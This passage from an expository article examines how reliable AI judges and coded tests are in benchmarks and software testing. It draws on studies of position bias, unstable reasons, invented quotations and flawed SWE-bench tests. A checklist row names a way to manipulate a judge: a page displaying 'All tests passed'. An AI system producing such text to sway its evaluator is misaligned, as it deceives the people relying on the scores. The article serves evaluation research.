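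Comparisons with human testers support the scoring inference but provide little evidence for extrapolation, because the testers check the same steps as the judge. If no test covers deleting a Zeeter account, the testers and the judge can agree on every verdict even though the delete button is broken. Finding out whether the suite misses important features requires information from outside it, such as users' bug reports.

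Whether a score is good enough to base a decision on depends on the decision. Using a different judge for EvoWeb changed the models' scores a lot but their ranking only a little, so the benchmark is better suited to ranking models than to checking them against a fixed pass mark.

Kane stressed that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that evidence about AI systems often comes from separate studies, which may not fit together. Vibe Code Bench may be an example, because its 86.4% agreement with human reviewers applies to the judge from March, not to the procedure that Vals AI has used since November. The old figure can't support the current scores without evidence that the new procedure is at least as accurate.

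### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges, which compared pairs of written answers. They showed each pair in both orders to measure position bias. A judge that judged only on quality would favour each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but it favoured one position about 69% of the time. A judge that decided 38% of the pairs on position alone and the rest on quality would produce the same figure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable (0.988) and favoured one position about 63% of the time.

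A judge in a pass-or-fail test can favour one verdict, much as a judge comparing two answers can favour the first or the second. A judge that passes everything gives the same verdict every time, however the prompt is worded, so its rewording effect in *JudgeSense* would be zero.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement with people makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a set of answers that people had compared in pairs, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that would lower the result only to:

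(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The raw percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The judges may therefore be fairly good at choosing the better answer but poor at recognising when two answers are equally good. The same distinction matters for tests with a "partial" verdict, which was involved in most disagreements in the EvoWeb audit.

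A judge can also agree with people by using a shortcut. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These programs reproduced 67.4% of the human choices in a sample from MT-Bench without assessing whether the answers were good. A judge of web applications could similarly fail every page with an error message and pass all the others. It might agree with people on most tests but would miss every wrong total on a page without an error message.

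Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where the judge has to recognise objectively correct answers. So Salva's low error rates with the same model may not hold for tests that require harder reasoning than his simple, carefully written steps did.

### Steady verdicts with changing reasons

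A judge usually gives a reason with its verdict, and the reason can change even if the verdict doesn't. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, check 320 short texts like those a human resources department might write. Each judge evaluated every text 90 times at temperature zero, and on average more than 99% of the repeated verdicts agreed.

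A program grouped the judges' reasons by the evidence they cited and measured the share of runs in the largest group. For a rule limiting a text to 200 words, the largest group contained only 19% of the runs on average. The judges cited different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another, but usually reached the same verdict.

The verdict may still be right. If the text has 190 words, both counts lead to the correct answer, but if it has 205, the judge may be passing it every time because of a false count. Shergadwala measured how often the verdicts repeated, not how often they were right, so the experiment does not show how common such errors are.

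It is less worrying that a judge's reasons change between runs when several good reasons support the same judgement. To show that a text is "action-oriented", a judge might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. The largest group for this criterion contained only 35% of the runs, but both words could be valid evidence.

The judge's reasons were much steadier when it had to find specific items. For a rule that required at least two project examples, the largest group contained 96% of the runs. Shergadwala recommends checking everything possible with code and leaving only the rest to a judge. Code can check, for example, an assertion that "Course" appears exactly four times on a page.

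Judges can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) had three AI models classify research papers and quote the sentence that supported each answer. A program could not find 8% to 10% of the quotations anywhere in the papers. A testing system could run the same check by searching the recorded page for any text the judge quotes. This would catch invented evidence, but not a real quotation that fails to support the verdict.

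### Testing in both directions

Repeats and equivalent rewordings test whether a verdict stays the same when it should. A two-sided test also checks whether it changes when it should. Chen and colleagues measure the two separately:

- The *hold rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
- The *change rate* is the share of verdicts that change after an edit that changes the correct verdict.

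A judge that passes everything has a hold rate (which the paper calls invariance) of 100% and a change rate (construct sensitivity) of 0%. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite rates. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two rates would give each of them 50%.

In the Zeeter feed test, the verdict should stay the same if someone changes the background colour or replaces "sort the feed by Newest" with "choose Newest as the sort order". It should change if someone breaks the sorting or edits the assertion to require the second post to be below the first instead of above it.

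*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that generates two kinds of edit to answers. Some edits change only an answer's layout, wording or length, while others change whether it meets the criterion. In a small trial with four judges, average accuracy on answers whose correct verdict had been reversed was 50% on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench, both safety benchmarks.

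These figures are rough, since each benchmark contributed only about ten answers. Some errors may also come from the edits, which an AI model wrote. The model's safety training may have kept it from producing a clear violation.

The tool can also edit records of agents at work, a use closer to agent-judged testing. Dev and colleagues used it to add violations to 16 records and to correct the agent's behaviour in another 16. People revised most of the records with added violations because the AI's edits were often inadequate.

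| Judge | Violations recognised | Corrected records accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same overall accuracy, but Claude missed more violations and Gemini rejected more good records. With so few records, these differences could be due to chance. Still, a team that wants to catch defects before a release might prefer rejecting some good records to missing violations.

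### When the criterion is reversed

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., September 2026) reports the most striking failures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether answers in medical conversations met criteria written by clinicians. The researchers kept each answer the same and had another small model reverse the criterion. The judge failed to change its verdict for 83.2% of the answers by a Gemma model and 67.8% of those by a Llama model.

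Some of these unchanged verdicts may be correct, because reversing a criterion does not always reverse the right verdict. If the original criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and the reversed one requires an incorrect dose, an answer that gives no dose should fail both. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but some of these cases may remain.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed. For each criterion, an AI model wrote one answer that was supposed to meet it and another that was supposed to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. This sets an upper limit on s − f, the difference between the judge's pass rates on good and bad work:

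s − f = share of pairs where only the good answer passes − share where only the bad answer passes

The first share is 0.377 and the second can't be negative, so s − f is at most 0.38 for these answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol on real spreadsheets, s − f was 0.87. Badly constructed answers could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a program to predict the verdict from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. It did better than chance, but this is weaker evidence of a faulty judge. Some criteria are so easy that most answers meet them, so a program could predict well even if every verdict were correct.

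Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and the percentages probably do not apply to current frontier judges. The newer judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed many verdicts when the safety policy became more lenient, and WebTestPilot found nearly all the bugs planted in the web applications it tested. Stronger judges therefore do respond to changes in the criterion and the software, at least when the changes are large enough.

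Subtle changes are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it sound more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The researchers converted the judges' numerical ratings into verdicts, using a cutoff for each judge that kept the hold rate above 90%.

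| Judge | Hold rate | Change rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 31.9% |

The judges noticed changes in scope more often than changes in certainty (38% against 26%). They noticed stronger words such as "all" in 44.5% of cases, but a deleted "may" or similar hedge in only 21%. A single change rate can therefore hide which kinds of error a judge usually misses. A team testing a shop could measure separate rates for missing buttons, wrong totals and items in the wrong order.

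These results show that a high hold rate does not guarantee a high change rate, even in some newer models. All seven models were small or inexpensive, so the best current judges may perform differently. Spotting a deleted "may" is also probably harder than noticing that a feed is in the wrong order. Measuring the size of the problem in agent-judged testing would require an experiment on software, with both harmless changes and real defects.

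### Whether errors compound

Caban argues that errors from different stages of an evaluation multiply. The model has three stages: choosing the tasks, simulating the user and judging the result. Each has a validity from 0 to 1, and the validity of the whole evaluation is at most the product of the three. For example:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

In agent-judged testing, the agent that operates the software could take the place of the simulated user. Even a perfect judge could not then make up for badly chosen tests or an agent that clicks the wrong link.

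This is a useful warning, but 0.42 is not a measured share of correct verdicts. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a proven theorem. The three factors measure different things, and a kappa of 0.75 does not mean 75% of the information survives. Errors can also cancel out in an average, as they nearly did on EvoWeb's functional tests.

Caban applied the model to five benchmark configurations but could not calculate total validity for any of them, because the measure of the judging stage was missing or undefined. The firmest result is that 26 of the 55 papers in a survey of agent evaluation reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of problem, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

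The main reply to this criticism is that some decisions can tolerate a lot of error. Caban also says that agent evaluation is not worthless. In most of the human audits, judges agreed with people on more than 80% of verdicts, and the best judges tested by Norman and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Judges with that level of agreement are accurate enough to rank systems that are far apart, even with some bias.

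Suppose system A truly passes 80% of the tests and system B 60%. The judge gives a pass on 85% of the tests A truly passes and 95% of those B truly passes. It also gives a pass on 5% of the tests each system fails. A's observed score is then 69% and B's is 59%. The bias halves the gap but leaves the order unchanged. With A still at 80%, it would reverse the order only if the true gap were less than about 9 points.

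The reply is convincing when the gap is large, the judge has been compared with people on similar tests, and the error rates do not differ too much between systems. It does not justify treating 69% as the true share of working features. It also assumes that the suite covers what users need, which agreement on the existing tests can't show.

### Coded tests that reject correct solutions

Replacing the judge with code removes most of the variation between runs, but the tests can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the coded tests for 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, selected because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

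In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python type hints to a program that draws diagrams. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which wasn't mentioned in the task, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description.

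The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed. But the audit still found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Their tests can produce the same false fail on every run.

These flaws can also distort comparisons between models. In one task based on the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 remembered from its training that Django had added this parameter in a later version. A model trained on the original project can therefore pass where an equally good programmer without that knowledge would fail. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of the flawed tests and the models' prior exposure to the problems.

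An agent-judged test can avoid one of these problems because it can accept software that works regardless of its internal names. A judge can also handle language better than a simple rule. Caban gives the example of a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" as the capital of France, even if the answer is that Paris is not the capital. In an experiment that Caban cites, agreement with human raters (kappa) was 0.05 for a text-matching rule and 0.57 for GPT-4o mini as a judge. The two human raters agreed with each other more closely still, at 0.84.

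### What a sound outcome check requires

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which applies to both coded tests and AI judges. They distinguish two requirements. *Outcome validity* means that a pass shows the task was completed. *Task validity* means that completing the task requires the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

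Several items on the checklist translate directly to the Zeeter suite:

| What the checklist asks for | What this could mean for Zeeter |
|---|---|
| Evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people | Compare verdicts with human ones and repeat some of the tests |
| Resistance to manipulation | Make sure that a page displaying "All tests passed" does not influence the judge |
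| Tests that cover all relevant parts | Check both "Newest" and "Trending" |
| A clean starting state | Delete old accounts so that sign-up doesn't fail because a username is taken |
| Acceptance of every valid result | Allow different layouts if the posts are in the right order |

The checklist's two items on AI judges do not specifically require a rewording test, so a benchmark could satisfy both without showing that its scores hold when the instructions are reworded without changing their meaning. The benchmark would also need two-sided tests to show that the judge notices small defects.

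A simple way to check a test suite is to run it on an agent that does nothing and see which tests pass. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. Some requests were impossible to fulfil, and the benchmark counted doing nothing as the correct result for those.

A software team can do something similar by removing one feature and rerunning the tests. If a test of that feature still passes, either the judge missed the defect or the scoring rule allowed it, as Vibe Code Bench's old 90% rule could.
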